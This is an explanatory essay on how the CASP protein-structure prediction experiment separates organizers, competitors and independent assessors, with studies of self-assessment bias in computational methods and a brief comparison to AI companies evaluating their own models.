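# Separating organizers, predictors and independent assessors: CASP's division of roles and its use for testing frontier AI

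## What CASP is and who does what in it

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests computer methods for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. It has taken place every two years since 1994. Research groups and companies receive the sequence of a molecule whose shape is not yet public and submit the shape they have computed. Outside scientists then compare these predictions with the shape measured in a laboratory. The seventeenth round, CASP17, led up to a conference in Rome that opened on 30 November 2026.

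CASP became famous in 2020, when AlphaFold2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, computed many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, presents the result as the end of a 50-year-old problem. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received half of the prize. One group of people ran the 2020 round, a second group, which included DeepMind, competed in it, and a third judged the results, so DeepMind neither chose the test proteins nor marked its own answers. CASP has divided the work this way since its first round.

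### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Chains can be a few dozen to several thousand amino acids long. Inside the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, and the shape gives the protein its function, for example as a hormone or as an enzyme that drives a chemical reaction.

Two findings made protein folding look like a problem for computers. Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein, let it refold and got the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the amino acid sequence alone determines the structure. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal calculated that a chain of just 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes. Trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a real chain folds in milliseconds. Nobody can therefore find a protein's structure from its sequence by checking every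 possible shape.

Predicting a protein's structure means computing, from its sequence, where the atoms of the folded chain sit in space. Laboratories can also measure the structure, most often by X-ray crystallography (which infers it from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays) or cryo-electron microscopy (which takes images of frozen molecules). But a measurement has often taken years, and for some proteins it has not worked at all. Sequences are easier to obtain because biologists can read them off a genome.

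A modeler who tests a prediction method on proteins whose structures are already in the public archive may know the answers, so the test may not show whether the method works. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, describe the early 1990s as a time of great excitement about new methods that then did badly in real use. They write that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures that the predictors had already seen. CASP's founders concluded in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) that predictions show how useful a method is only if the people making them don't know the answers.

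A structure that a laboratory has measured but not yet published makes a good test question because the answer is a fact of nature that the organizers cannot influence and the competitors cannot look up. At an online meeting in August 2020, the models from one group, later revealed to be DeepMind, looked so good that Nick Grishin, one of the judges, remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating somehow. Lupas and colleagues, who were also judging that year, entered a receptor protein whose structure they had failed for almost a decade to work out from their X-ray data. Nobody could have leaked the answer because nobody had it. With DeepMind's models, Lupas and colleagues solved the structure easily.

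CASP's main measure of how closely a model of a single protein matches the measured structure is GDT_TS. The scorers lay the computed backbone over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter). CASP's *Results Table HELP* defines GDT_TS as the average of those four percentages. A model with 40 percent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 therefore scores 70. By Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, a model that scores near 20 is mostly random, one near 50 has the overall arrangement right, and one above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

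### One round from start to finish

The table follows the CASP17 calendar (CASP, 2026). A "target" is a molecule posed as a prediction problem, "predictors" are the competitors, and "assessors" are the outside judges.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Registration opens | Predictors |
| 13 April | Trial run for automatic servers begins | Prediction Center, predictors |
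| 27 April | First week of targets begins | Organizers, Prediction Center |
| 10 July | Last day to offer a target | Laboratories |
| 31 July | Last day for releasing targets | Organizers, Prediction Center |
| August to October | Scoring and judging | Prediction Center, assessors |
| 11 September | Season over (the plan was 31 August) | Predictors |
| 29 November | Results due on the website | Prediction Center |
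| 30 November | Conference opens in Rome | All of them |

CASP cannot run without unpublished structures from laboratories. A laboratory can offer a structure as a target through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. It must then keep the structure confidential until the predictors have submitted their predictions. In the seventh round, four targets were dropped because information about them came out too early, according to the organizers' overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007).

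The organizers are a committee of five scientists. Its chair, John Moult of the University of Maryland, founded CASP with another member, Krzysztof Fidelis of the University of California, Davis. The committee collects the targets, sets the rules, appoints the assessors and decides what kinds of problem a round will contain. Each kind of problem is a "category" with its own assessors. For CASP17, the organizers deliberately picked areas where current AI methods still do badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and molecules that switch between several shapes.

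Staff at the Prediction Center, an office at Davis, send out the sequences, collect the models and keep them secure, calculate the standard scores and run the website. Fidelis and a third organizer, Andriy Kryshtafovych, work at the same university, so the organizers are not wholly separate from the people who calculate the scores.

Anyone may register as a predictor. A count that CASP posted during the season shows 269 registered groups, including 74 automatic servers that return an answer without human help. The organizers give some targets to all groups and others only to servers. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, expert groups usually have two weeks for a target and servers 72 hours, and a team may submit up to five models per target. Predictors must also describe their method in a short abstract; without one, they get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.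 As of the seventh round, predictors also voted on CASP policy at a meeting held during each conference, according to Moult and colleagues.

The assessors receive the models and the standard scores, may add measures of their own, and decide what the results mean. CASP bars them from competing in the category they judge. In the seventh round, the organizers also hid the competitors' names until the assessors had presented their results to one another. Predictors must send questions to a general address, not to an assessor. For CASP17, the organizers named assessors in five categories. Dawid Zyla of the University of Colorado is the only assessor listed for immune complexes, and a team from several institutions, led by Gaetano Montelione of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is assessing molecules with more than one shape.

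CASP also has a seven-member scientific advisory board, which has no assigned step in the published calendar. Its members include John Jumper and David Baker, whose programs have both competed in CASP, so the board, unlike the assessors, is not made up of outsiders.

CASP results can reach the press long before the assessors' papers are published. On the day the Rome conference opened, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including one for single proteins. Their information came from the supercomputer center, itself one of the competitors. The assessors' papers on CASP16, held in 2024, fill a journal issue dated January 2026.

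That earlier round gives the best idea of the scale. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) counted 110 research groups from 22 countries, which used 200 methods and sent in over 128,000 submissions. The assessors judged them on 101 targets supplied by 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries. The organizers, who wrote the overview, said in it that CASP could not function without the assessors.

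### The first round and its three outside teams

CASP1, held in 1994, was much smaller. Moult and his fellow organizers looked for targets through personal contacts, mass emails and appeals at scientific meetings. They gathered information on 33 proteins, but laboratories did not solve some of these in time and made others public with too little notice, so predictors submitted models for only 24. Thirty-five teams took part between March and October. The organizers tried especially hard to recruit the better-known modelers and mostly succeeded, but of the people they considered key in one category, two declined and two agreed but never sent anything.

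There were three categories, each with a team of outside judges. Michael James of the University of Alberta led the team for comparative modeling, in which the predictor starts from a related protein of known structure. Shoshana Wodak of the Free University of Brussels led the team for threading, in which a program checks which fold in a library of known folds fits the sequence. Fred Cohen of the University of California, San Francisco, led the team for the hardest category, ab initio prediction, in which the predictor has little information besides the sequence. The meeting book, CASP's *Meeting on Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (1994), lists the organizers and these three reviewers separately, with no name in common.

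The assessors had one month between the end of the prediction period and the meeting, held that December at the Asilomar conference center in California. The organizers had written guidelines for the judging but let the assessors extend and change them as they saw fit. The assessors opened each day of the meeting with a review lecture and chose which predictors would speak after them. Each assessment team also wrote a paper for a special issue of the journal *Proteins*, and Moult, Pedersen and colleagues called the outcome of the assessors' work the primary results of the experiment.

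Those results were poor. The organizers wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions" and thought this was the main value of the exercise. They also warned readers against using the results to condemn or exalt any particular group, because there were few predictions and the assessment methods had changed along the way.

### The reason for outside judges

In 1995 the organizers argued for blind predictions but gave no separate argument for outside judges. They gave one later, in their overview of the seventh round. Moult and colleagues write there that a key principle of CASP is that independent assessors have primary responsibility for judging what the results mean. They argue that outside assessors bring in new ideas and keep the organizers from imposing their own biases on the outcome.

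The organizers were worried about their own biases rather than about competitors marking their own work. In the paper on CASP1 they wrote of "us predictors", so they belonged to the field they were testing and presumably had views about which approaches deserved to win. People who have spent years building a test may also want it to show progress.

It matters who judges the models because numerical scores are generally not enough for a final verdict on a method, as Moult and colleagues make clear. For the hardest proteins in the seventh round, the assessors found GDT_TS good for drawing up a shortlist, but then had to look at the models by eye to rank them.

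The organizers want outside assessors to bring new ideas and prevent bias. The overview gives several examples of new ideas. Randy Read, one of the assessors, asked whether a model was accurate enough to help a crystallographer solve the structure from X-ray data, which is a more practical test than a distance score. The overview has no examples of prevented bias, which may be unavoidable because such bias would leave no trace in the results. Preventing bias is therefore the organizers' stated aim, not a measured effect.

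The same question arises for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own systems, and often the same company picks the tests, runs them, decides which results are worrying and writes the report. In CASP's terms, it is organizer, predictor and assessor at once. This creates a difficulty even if the company is honest, just as CASP's organizers handed the judging to others without accusing themselves of fraud. The company also has far more money at stake than they did. CASP can compare predictions with a protein shape measured in a laboratory, but nobody can measure an AI system's safety that way, so the verdict depends more on judgement and it matters more who the judge is.

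## Why competitors may not judge

According to the CASP website for the 2026 round, assessors "cannot take part in the relevant parts of the experiment as predictors". Someone who assesses RNA structures therefore may not submit predictions of them, but may still compete in another part of the same round, such as antibodies. CASP also bans predictors from contacting assessors, which makes it harder for predictors to lobby for a scoring method that would suit them.

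The word "relevant" limits the ban to one category in one round, so an assessor may have competed in the same category two years earlier and may compete in it again two years later. The published rule also applies only to the assessors themselves, not to their colleagues or former students.

Barring assessors only from the category they judge works best if each category attracts different competitors, but the same groups often enter several. After the seventh round, in 2006, Moult and colleagues wrote that methods in the three categories for three-dimensional models increasingly overlapped, and that several of the best groups were near the top in at least two of them. An assessor who judged one of these categories while competing in another would have been judging their own rivals. A ban on competing anywhere in the round would remove this problem, but it would probably make assessors harder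 to find, because their laboratories could not compete until the next round two years later.

### How authors rate their own methods

CASP has used outside judges from the start, so it has no round judged by competitors to compare with the others. The best evidence on what happens when competitors judge comes from neighboring fields, where the people who invent a method for analyzing data usually test it themselves.

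Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. None of the papers presented its method as good but not the best. Norel and colleagues partly blame the journals, whose referees and editorial policies require authors to compare their method with others, forcing them to be "judge, jury and executioner". Most authors who reported the best performance had used only one or two performance measures. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues conclude that many authors report the measures on which their method does well, often without meaning to mislead.

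The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks on programs that align short stretches of DNA. Each speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best.

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster found the same pattern in their own survey, reported in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013). Authors often reported that their new method was better than existing ones and never that it was worse. An earlier draft, *A plea for neutral comparison studies* (2012), pointed out that hundreds of authors had been claiming for twelve years that their new methods for classifying gene-activity data were better than existing ones.

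Counts like these don't prove bias, because new methods should beat old ones if a field is making progress, and a method that loses may never get into a journal. To separate bias from progress, people who invented neither method need to compare the same two again. The speakers in the blog post unintentionally did something like this for Bowtie, since none of them had a reason to prefer it to the other programs further down the table.

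Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, systematically compared inventors' evaluations of their own methods with later evaluations by others. The methods clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. The team searched 27 studies for pairs of methods that had been compared both by the inventors of the newer one and, at least once later, by researchers who had invented neither. Many of these later researchers were presenting a third method of their own, so they wanted to beat both older methods but had no obvious favorite between them.

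The inventors ranked the newer method above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7 percent. In the later, neutral comparisons, the newer method won 64.3 percent of the time (49.5 of 77, counting a tie as half). If the two methods were equally good, the figure would be about 50 percent. So the newer methods were probably better on average, but by much less than their inventors' papers suggested. When Buchka and colleagues counted each separate analysis within a paper, the gap was smaller, with the newer method winning 83.2 percent of the inventors' analyses and 61.2 percent of the neutral ones.

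These figures are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which type of paper each one came from and expected to find bias. They counted wins without measuring their size. They could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons came from the same papers or involved the same methods. Some of the gap would appear even if inventors were perfectly honest, because a method that got lucky in its first test is more likely to be published and will then do worse in the next one.

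Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to find out where such gaps come from. For each of two tasks, they took two methods built by different teams and reproduced the results in each team's paper. They then tested each method with the data, competing methods and measures that the other team had chosen. Three of the four methods did worse in the other team's test.

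In the first task, the programs use molecular data to sort cancer patients into groups, and a good grouping separates patients who survive for different lengths of time. PINSPlus succeeded on 25 of the 34 data sets in its inventors' own test and clearly beat its competitors. In the test designed by the inventors of a rival program, NEMO, it came sixth on one of the survival measures. NEMO did better in the PINSPlus inventors' test than PINSPlus did in NEMO's. It succeeded on only 16 of the 34 data sets but still beat the methods other than PINSPlus.

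The second task was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. The method SFMEB performed best in 13 of the 15 simulated settings its inventors chose, but worst in 17 of the 24 settings chosen by the team behind a competing method, MBCdeg. MBCdeg performed worst in 10 of the 15 settings chosen by SFMEB's inventors.

In both tasks, changing the data made the most difference. This surprised Nießl and colleagues in the cancer task, because both teams had used the same kinds of data from the same public archive. All ten cancers in NEMO's test were among the 34 in the test by PINSPlus's inventors, where PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of those ten. But the two teams had cleaned and filtered the data differently, and a reader of either paper could hardly have guessed that this would decide the ranking. Nießl and colleagues think this difference explains most of PINSPlus's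 drop in performance.

Nießl and colleagues do not accuse any of the four teams of rigging a test, and four methods are too few to generalize from. They found that SFMEB's inventors had miscalculated some scores because of a default setting in their software, but this error favored competing methods. NEMO's inventors had added their method to a comparison they had already published, so they had settled most of the test's design before they had results for NEMO. That may be why NEMO held up best, though it is only one case.

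The people who gathered this evidence have views of their own. Anne-Laure Boulesteix, the lead author of the plea for neutral comparisons, also worked on both of the later studies, and according to Simply Statistics Stolovitzky helped to develop DREAM, a series of challenges in which the organizers fix the test and developers submit entries. The effect probably runs in the same direction elsewhere, but its size will depend on how much of the test the inventors control. In all of these studies the inventors controlled nearly everything: the data, the measures, the settings of rival methods and the write-up, whereas a CASP predictor controls only their own submission. Letting predictors judge would therefore probably distort CASP's results by less than the 20 to 30 percentage points that Buchka and colleagues found. An AI company that tests its own model has a degree of control closer to that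 of the inventors in these studies.

### What the ban prevents

People who develop a method can bias a test of it in several ways. Barring competitors from judging deals with only some of these, and CASP relies on other rules for the rest.

| How bias enters | What limits it in CASP | Does the ban help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data that suit the method | Laboratories supply the targets, and groups cannot pick their own | Partly |
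| Choosing a measure that suits the method | Standard scores; assessors with no entry in the category | Yes |
| Tuning one's own method and neglecting rivals' | Each group runs its own method | No |
| Leaving out failures | Deadlines before the answer is public; limits on entries | Partly |
| Adjusting the method until it passes a known test | Unpublished answers | No |

The ban on competitors judging matters most for the choice of measure, because CASP lets its assessors choose quite freely how to score models. In the seventh round, Torsten Schwede introduced a score for how well models reproduced hydrogen bonds, and by this score many models were better than people had thought. Neil Clarke, who judged the hardest proteins, introduced another score and changed the criteria for one kind of prediction. Moult and colleagues praise both as examples of what independent assessors contribute. But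 a competitor with the same freedom could look at all the models first and then invent a score on which their own did well. They might do this without noticing, since people easily find good reasons for the measure that favors them.

Fixing the measures in advance would not remove all of this freedom. In a doctoral thesis, Sauer reworked an existing comparison of methods and showed how easily one can get a favorable result by varying analysis choices, such as how to treat missing results and how to turn scores into a ranking. CASP assessors face similar choices, because not all groups submit models for every target.

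Assessors also have some power over the data. In the seventh round they cancelled three targets because the measured structures were of poor quality, and they helped decide which proteins belonged in the hardest category. An assessor who was also competing could have cancelled a target that their own group had predicted badly.

Banning competitors from judging does not by itself prevent the neglect of rival methods. Buchka and colleagues describe how the inventors of a new method look for a bug when it gives a strange result, but accept a strange result from a competing method and move on. CASP addresses this by having each group debug its own method.

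CASP's limits on registration do more to prevent hidden failures than the ban on competitors judging. Without them, a group could enter ten versions of a method and later talk only about the one that did best. Under CASP's *Registration Instructions*, the same people can generally register only one ordinary group and one automatic server. They may ask for more, for example to test two quite different methods. Assessors and organizers later check whether the extra groups really differed and can disqualify them if they didn't. A competitor serving as an assessor could therefore help disqualify a rival, which is another reason to keep competitors out of that role.

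### Organizers who compete

If the choice of data matters as much as it did in the experiment by Nießl and colleagues, it also matters whether the people who choose CASP's targets and categories compete. At least one of them, CASP's chair John Moult, has competed. He and Ram Samudrala submitted five protein models, built from related known structures, to the second round in 1996. They say in *Handling context-sensitivity in protein structures using graph theory* that they built the models blind.

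The ban would not have stopped Moult, because it covers assessors and he was an organizer. The 2026 rules are no stricter on this point, since CASP's registration instructions make no exception for organizers. An organizer who enters must therefore follow the same rules as any other predictor, submitting before the answer is public and having someone else judge the result.

These rules protect against organizers marking their own work, but less well against organizers who learn about a target before other groups do or who favor a category in which their own laboratory is strong. There is no evidence that Moult did either, and five models in one early round could hardly have shaped the whole experiment. But CASP could easily close this gap by barring organizers from competing or by publishing a list of their laboratories' entries.

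The case of Schwede, who is now an organizer, is less clear. His group at the University of Basel runs SWISS-MODEL, an automatic server for predicting protein structures. The performance comparison in the server's 2018 paper, *SWISS-MODEL*, comes from a different test called CAMEO, so it does not show an organizer's group competing in CASP. Each week, CAMEO takes the sequences of proteins whose structures the Protein Data Bank is about to release, sends them to all participating servers at the same time and scores the answers automatically.

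Automatic scoring gives a biased judge much less influence over the results, but developers can still choose which results to emphasize. SWISS-MODEL's developers report that their server was the fastest and did especially well on binding sites, where other molecules attach to the protein. They also published the full results, so readers can check the measures on which it did less well.

### The experts CASP leaves out

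The obvious objection to the ban is that the people who know most about a kind of prediction are usually competing in it. They know which errors matter, which targets are easier than they look and where a method is weak, and an outsider may miss all of this.

The objection is strongest for tests in which outsiders also run the methods. Nießl and colleagues admit that their own lack of experience may explain part of what they found. For example, PINSPlus's inventors might have prepared the other team's data differently before running their program on it. Two of the competing methods require the user to decide from a set of plots how many groups of patients there are, which depends partly on skill. Nießl and colleagues suggest asking the inventors to check the settings or letting them run their own methods, as in the DREAM challenges. They add that a test by non-experts is also useful, because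 most people who use a method did not invent it.

CASP avoids this difficulty because its predictors run their own methods and outsiders judge only the answers. Predictors also submit estimates of their models' accuracy, which others compare with the measured structures. CASP reports that these estimates have been consistently reliable for proteins, so competitors can judge their own work well, at least when they know that somebody will check. For 2026 the organizers extended this self-assessment to RNA, DNA and proteins bound to small molecules.

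CASP loses the competitors' judgement of what the results mean. It gets some of this back at the conference, where the more successful groups give talks, and in the journal issue, where some of them publish papers. Moult and colleagues urged the groups writing these papers to discuss what had gone wrong as well as what had gone right. Readers know that these accounts come from competitors and can weigh them accordingly, which they could not do if the same person had written the official assessment.

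Boulesteix and her co-authors want more comparisons by people with no stake in the result. Buchka and colleagues explain that better behavior by inventors would not be enough, because even a completely honest inventor knows their own method better than its rivals and will tend to get better results from it. They ask journals to treat neutral comparisons as valuable research in themselves, which would also relieve scientists of some of the pressure to keep producing new methods.

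But neutral authors can still design a bad test. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to design a good comparison, and that some measures widely used in their own field are of doubtful relevance. They also could not check whether the authors they had counted as neutral had friends or enemies among the inventors. For CASP, then, it is not enough that an assessor has no entry in the category. The organizers have to find someone who understands the category about as well as the competitors do and is willing not to compete in it.

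## Choosing and rotating the assessors

From CASP's third round to its fifth (1998 to 2002), each category had a consultancy group of about ten veteran predictors who helped select its assessors. Predictors also voted on the next team of organizers. These arrangements gave the field a check on the organizers, but they also let people who might be competing influence who would judge them.

By the seventh round, in 2006, the organizers' description of how CASP works no longer mentioned the consultancy groups. Moult and colleagues listed five components, and gave the same list after the eighth round: the organizers, a discussion website called FORCASP, the predictors' meeting, the assessors and the Prediction Center. The organizers were responsible for all aspects of the experiment, and the predictors voted on policy, especially major changes. Neither list includes a body that took over the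 consultancy groups' part in choosing assessors, so the organizers seem to have kept that job.

The organizers still consult the field about what to test. According to *New prediction categories in CASP15*, they discussed new categories such as RNA with the advisory board before the 2022 round and surveyed modelers. Much less has been published about how they choose the assessors. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the assessors only as "invited", and CASP's page for the 2026 round lists them without explaining why they were chosen or stating a limit on how often they may serve.

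The organizers' power to choose the assessors is a weak point in the arrangement. CASP uses outside assessors partly to keep the organizers' biases out of the results, but organizers who favor an approach could appoint people who share that preference. There is no sign that they have done so, but publishing a short statement of how they choose assessors would take little effort and help outsiders trust the choice.

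### How often assessors return

The table lists the assessors of seven rounds. The names for 2020 come from the slides for that year's conference, CASP's *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem*. The names for the next two rounds come from the official pages, CASP (2022) and CASP (2024). The last column counts earlier service only in the rounds shown and in CASP4. For some categories, CASP names only the team leader.

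| Round | Assessors | Had judged before |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | Michael James (comparative modeling); Shoshana Wodak (threading); Fred Cohen (ab initio) | Nobody |
| CASP5 (2002) | Anna Tramontano (comparative modeling); Nick Grishin (fold recognition); Rob Russell (new folds) | Tramontano (CASP4) |
| CASP7 (2006) | Randy Read (high accuracy); Torsten Schwede (template-based); Neil Clarke (template-free); Alfonso Valencia (function); Michael Tress (domains); Lorenza Bordoli (disorder) | Nobody |
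| CASP14 (2020) | Nick Grishin, Lisa Kinch (topology); Andrei Lupas, Joana Pereira, Marcus Hartmann (high accuracy); Daniel Rigden (refinement); Alfonso Valencia, Rosalba Lepore (contacts); Chaok Seok (accuracy estimates); Ezgi Karaca (complexes); Sandor Vajda, Dima Kozakov (function); Marc Lensink, Shoshana Wodak (for CAPRI, a sister test) | Grishin (CASP5), Valencia (CASP7), Wodak (CASP1) |
| CASP15 (2022) | Daniel Rigden (single proteins); Ezgi Karaca (complexes); Gabriel Studer (accuracy estimates); Patrick Walters (ligands); Rhiju Das (RNA) | Rigden, Karaca (CASP14) |
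| CASP16 (2024) | Nick Grishin, Qian Cong (proteins and complexes); Randy Read (accuracy estimates); Michael Gilson (ligands); Rhiju Das, Eric Westhof (RNA); Gaetano Montelione (ensembles) | Das (CASP15), Grishin (CASP5, CASP14), Read (CASP7) |
| CASP17 (2026) | Dawid Zyla (immune complexes); Ronan Keegan (difficult proteins and complexes); Janani Durairaj (ligands); Marta Szachniuk, Maciej Antczak, Eric Westhof (RNA); Gaetano Montelione (ensembles) | Westhof, Montelione (CASP16) |

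CASP rotates its assessors, but not strictly. The last three rounds had 19 named assessor places. Five went to people who had assessed the previous round, and two more went to Grishin and Read, who had served earlier. Returning assessors therefore filled 37 percent of the places, and possibly more, because the table leaves out most earlier rounds.

Nobody appears more than twice in a row on the last four lists of assessors. Das, Karaca and Rigden each served two rounds in a row and then left the list, as Tramontano had done after serving in CASP4 and CASP5. Two consecutive rounds may be an informal limit, though that is only a guess from the pattern.

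How often the assessors change depends on the category. Ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins, have had a different assessor in each of the last three rounds. One of them, Walters, came from the drug company Relay Therapeutics, so assessors need not be academics. In RNA, the assessors' terms overlap. Das served alone in 2022 and with Westhof in 2024, and Westhof is serving with two newcomers to the list in 2026. CASP had already planned to involve the Poznan group of one newcomer, Szachniuk, in the 2022 assessment. RNA structure is a smaller field than protein structure, and there may not be many people who can judge it and are willing to sit out the competition.

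Counting names also misses assessors who work together. The assessors Studer (in 2022) and Durairaj (in 2026) were both based in Basel. Tress, who judged the prediction of domains (parts of a protein that fold separately) in 2006, co-wrote the assessment of the same problem in the next round, as the reference list of Moult and colleagues shows.

### What a new assessor brings

New assessors bring new measures, and good measures can stay in use after the assessor who introduced them leaves. In 2006, Read's crystallography test covered only the high-accuracy category. Moult and colleagues report that the 2008 assessment included such a test for all models built from a known related structure and also covered hydrogen bonds, as Schwede's had.

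The fourth round, in 2000, shows in more detail how much depends on the person who designs the scoring. Tramontano, Leplae and Morea (2001), in *Analysis and Assessment of Comparative Modeling Predictions in CASP4*, combined five measures of whether a model had the right overall fold: GDT_TS, the average error in the protein's core, the percentage of amino acids aligned correctly, the error in the biologically important regions, and the error in "loops", by which they meant the parts where the protein differs from its known relative.

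For each measure, the assessors first removed models that were more than two standard deviations worse than the average for that protein. They recalculated the average and standard deviation from the remaining models. A model's score was its distance from the new average, in units of half a standard deviation, multiplied by the share of the structure that the predictor modeled. For example, a model that was one standard deviation better than average and covered 80 percent of the protein would score 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. Finally, they added up each group's scores over all the proteins and all five measures.

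The Venclovas group came first with a total of 102.40, and the Baker group second with 102.29. If the assessors had left out the loops, Baker would have led by 86.42 to 83.13. The assessors had good reasons to include loops, since a modeler can't simply copy them from the related protein, but another assessor could reasonably have left them out.

Dividing by the number of domains changes the ranking much more. The Murzin group, which modeled only four domains while most of the leading groups modeled about 20, ranked 53rd by total score and first by average score. Tramontano and colleagues therefore added the two ranks, which put Venclovas first and Baker second again. They warned that CASP results could not be treated like those of a sports competition, partly because predictors may skip targets and any way of combining the measures is arbitrary.

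They also had to decide whom the assessment was for. Predictors want to know how they compare with their colleagues and whether their new ideas worked, while biologists want to know which method to use and how far to trust it. Tramontano and colleagues put the biologists first and identified the important regions of each protein with them in mind. If the same people judged every round, preferences like this could come to determine how the whole field measures success.

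Rotating assessors should also keep them from becoming too familiar with the competitors, but I expect this benefit to be smaller in CASP than it sounds.

The field is small, and most assessors will have met the leading competitors long before being appointed. Hiding the competitors' names probably reduces the risk of bias more than rotating the assessors does.

### What rotation costs

Each new assessor has to learn the job quickly. Tramontano and colleagues had a few weeks to evaluate hundreds of models from tens of groups, and called the task "overwhelming". They thought looking at every model was still the best way to judge quality, but there were too many. So they relied on numbers from the Prediction Center, then at Livermore in California, and looked at selected models to check their criteria for obvious flaws. They wrote that the work would have been impossible without the center's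 help.

New measures also make it harder to compare rounds. After the seventh round, Moult and colleagues noted that a change in how assessors scored contact predictions (predictions of which amino acids lie close together) affected how useful the methods appeared. A reader comparing the published results with the previous round's could have mistaken the change in scoring for a change in the methods.

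CASP limits these drawbacks by having old and new assessors meet. The assessment teams for the seventh round met the previous assessors at a planning meeting in New York in May 2006, the month the prediction season began. The teams for the eighth round did the same in Madrid in April 2008. This let new assessors ask, before most of the models arrived, what had worked and what had taken too long.

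Under CASP's 2026 rules, assessors should start from the scoring criteria of earlier rounds and may add their own. Where possible, CASP also evaluates the results by the previous round's criteria to show the effect of any changes. The 2022 and 2024 pages contain the same rule.

Keeping the same measures across rounds lets assessors report unwelcome findings, such as a lack of progress, with more confidence than if each new team used only its own. By GDT_TS, the quality of typical models for targets of middling difficulty roughly doubled between the first round and the seventh. Moult and colleagues used the same established measures and found no detectable progress between the seventh and eighth rounds, either for proteins with a known relative or for those without one.

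In 2022, CASP piloted categories for RNA, ligands and ensembles (sets of shapes that one molecule can take). Each assessment team tried out its own programs and measures, then recommended methods for the next round. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, the Prediction Center added these methods to its system in time for CASP16 and ran the evaluations itself, which left the new assessors more time for analysis.

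A new assessor who inherits the previous assessors' programs, criteria and advice is less likely to question them. As a compromise, CASP keeps the old scores and lets the new assessor add to them. This seems sensible, provided that assessors still have enough time to try something of their own.

### Assessors who become organizers or competitors

Some assessors later become organizers. Tramontano judged the fourth and fifth rounds and was an organizer by the sixth. Schwede judged in 2006 and was an organizer by 2020. Former assessors are obvious people to recruit because they know how much work assessment takes and which data it requires.

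But the roles of organizer and assessor have not always stayed separate afterwards. In the eighth round, one category tested how well programs could predict the quality of a model. The reference list of Moult and colleagues shows that Tramontano and Kryshtafovych, both organizers by then, wrote the assessment with Domenico Cozzetto. The category was one of the smaller ones, but having organizers assess it departed from CASP's principle of independent judging, even if they had experience as assessors.

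Other assessors later compete. Wodak judged threading in the first round, and Tramontano and colleagues' tables for the fourth round list a group registered as "Shoshana-Wodak" among the competitors. Vajda and Kozakov judged predictions of protein function in 2020. Four years later, a group called "kozakovvajda" placed ligands better than any other competing group by the main distance measure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues described the group's results on antibody complexes as impressive, though only partly successful.

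CASP's rules allow people to assess one round and compete in another, which could bias assessors in two ways. They might go easy on a competitor who could be judging them in two years, or promote a measure on which their own method is likely to do well later. Rotation weakens the second incentive, since the next assessor can add a measure that favors other methods. It doesn't weaken the first and may strengthen it, because it turns more competitors into future judges.

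### CAPRI's standing team

CAPRI, the Critical Assessment of PRotein Interactions, is a sister test of CASP that covers how proteins fit together. Like CASP, it uses unpublished structures, but it has kept largely the same evaluation team from round to round. Marc Lensink, for example, was first author of the paper on the 2014 joint CASP-CAPRI experiment and one of CAPRI's two assessors at the 2020 CASP conference.

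A standing team of assessors suits CAPRI. *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures* describes four rounds a year with only a few targets in each. Finding and training new assessors every three months would be impractical, whereas CASP has two years between rounds to do this.

The joint round with CASP17 was much bigger. CAPRI's *Round 65* lists 54 targets, released between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Predictors could submit up to 100 models for each target and had to rank their best five. In a second contest, "scorers" picked up to ten models per target from the predictors' models, which were anonymized and shuffled. The CAPRI evaluation team judges both contests "as usual", so competitors know roughly what to expect.

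CAPRI's permanent assessment team gives it experienced judges and consistent criteria, but CAPRI separates the roles less than CASP does. Lensink and Alexandre Bonvin, both members of CAPRI's management committee, chose which CASP17 targets CAPRI would use, so someone who had served as an assessor helped make that choice. A permanent team also has fewer occasions to notice that a measure it favors is no longer useful. CASP's assessors judge the top five models from CAPRI's participants as well, which gives competitors a second opinion from outside the permanent team.

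### Evidence from company auditors

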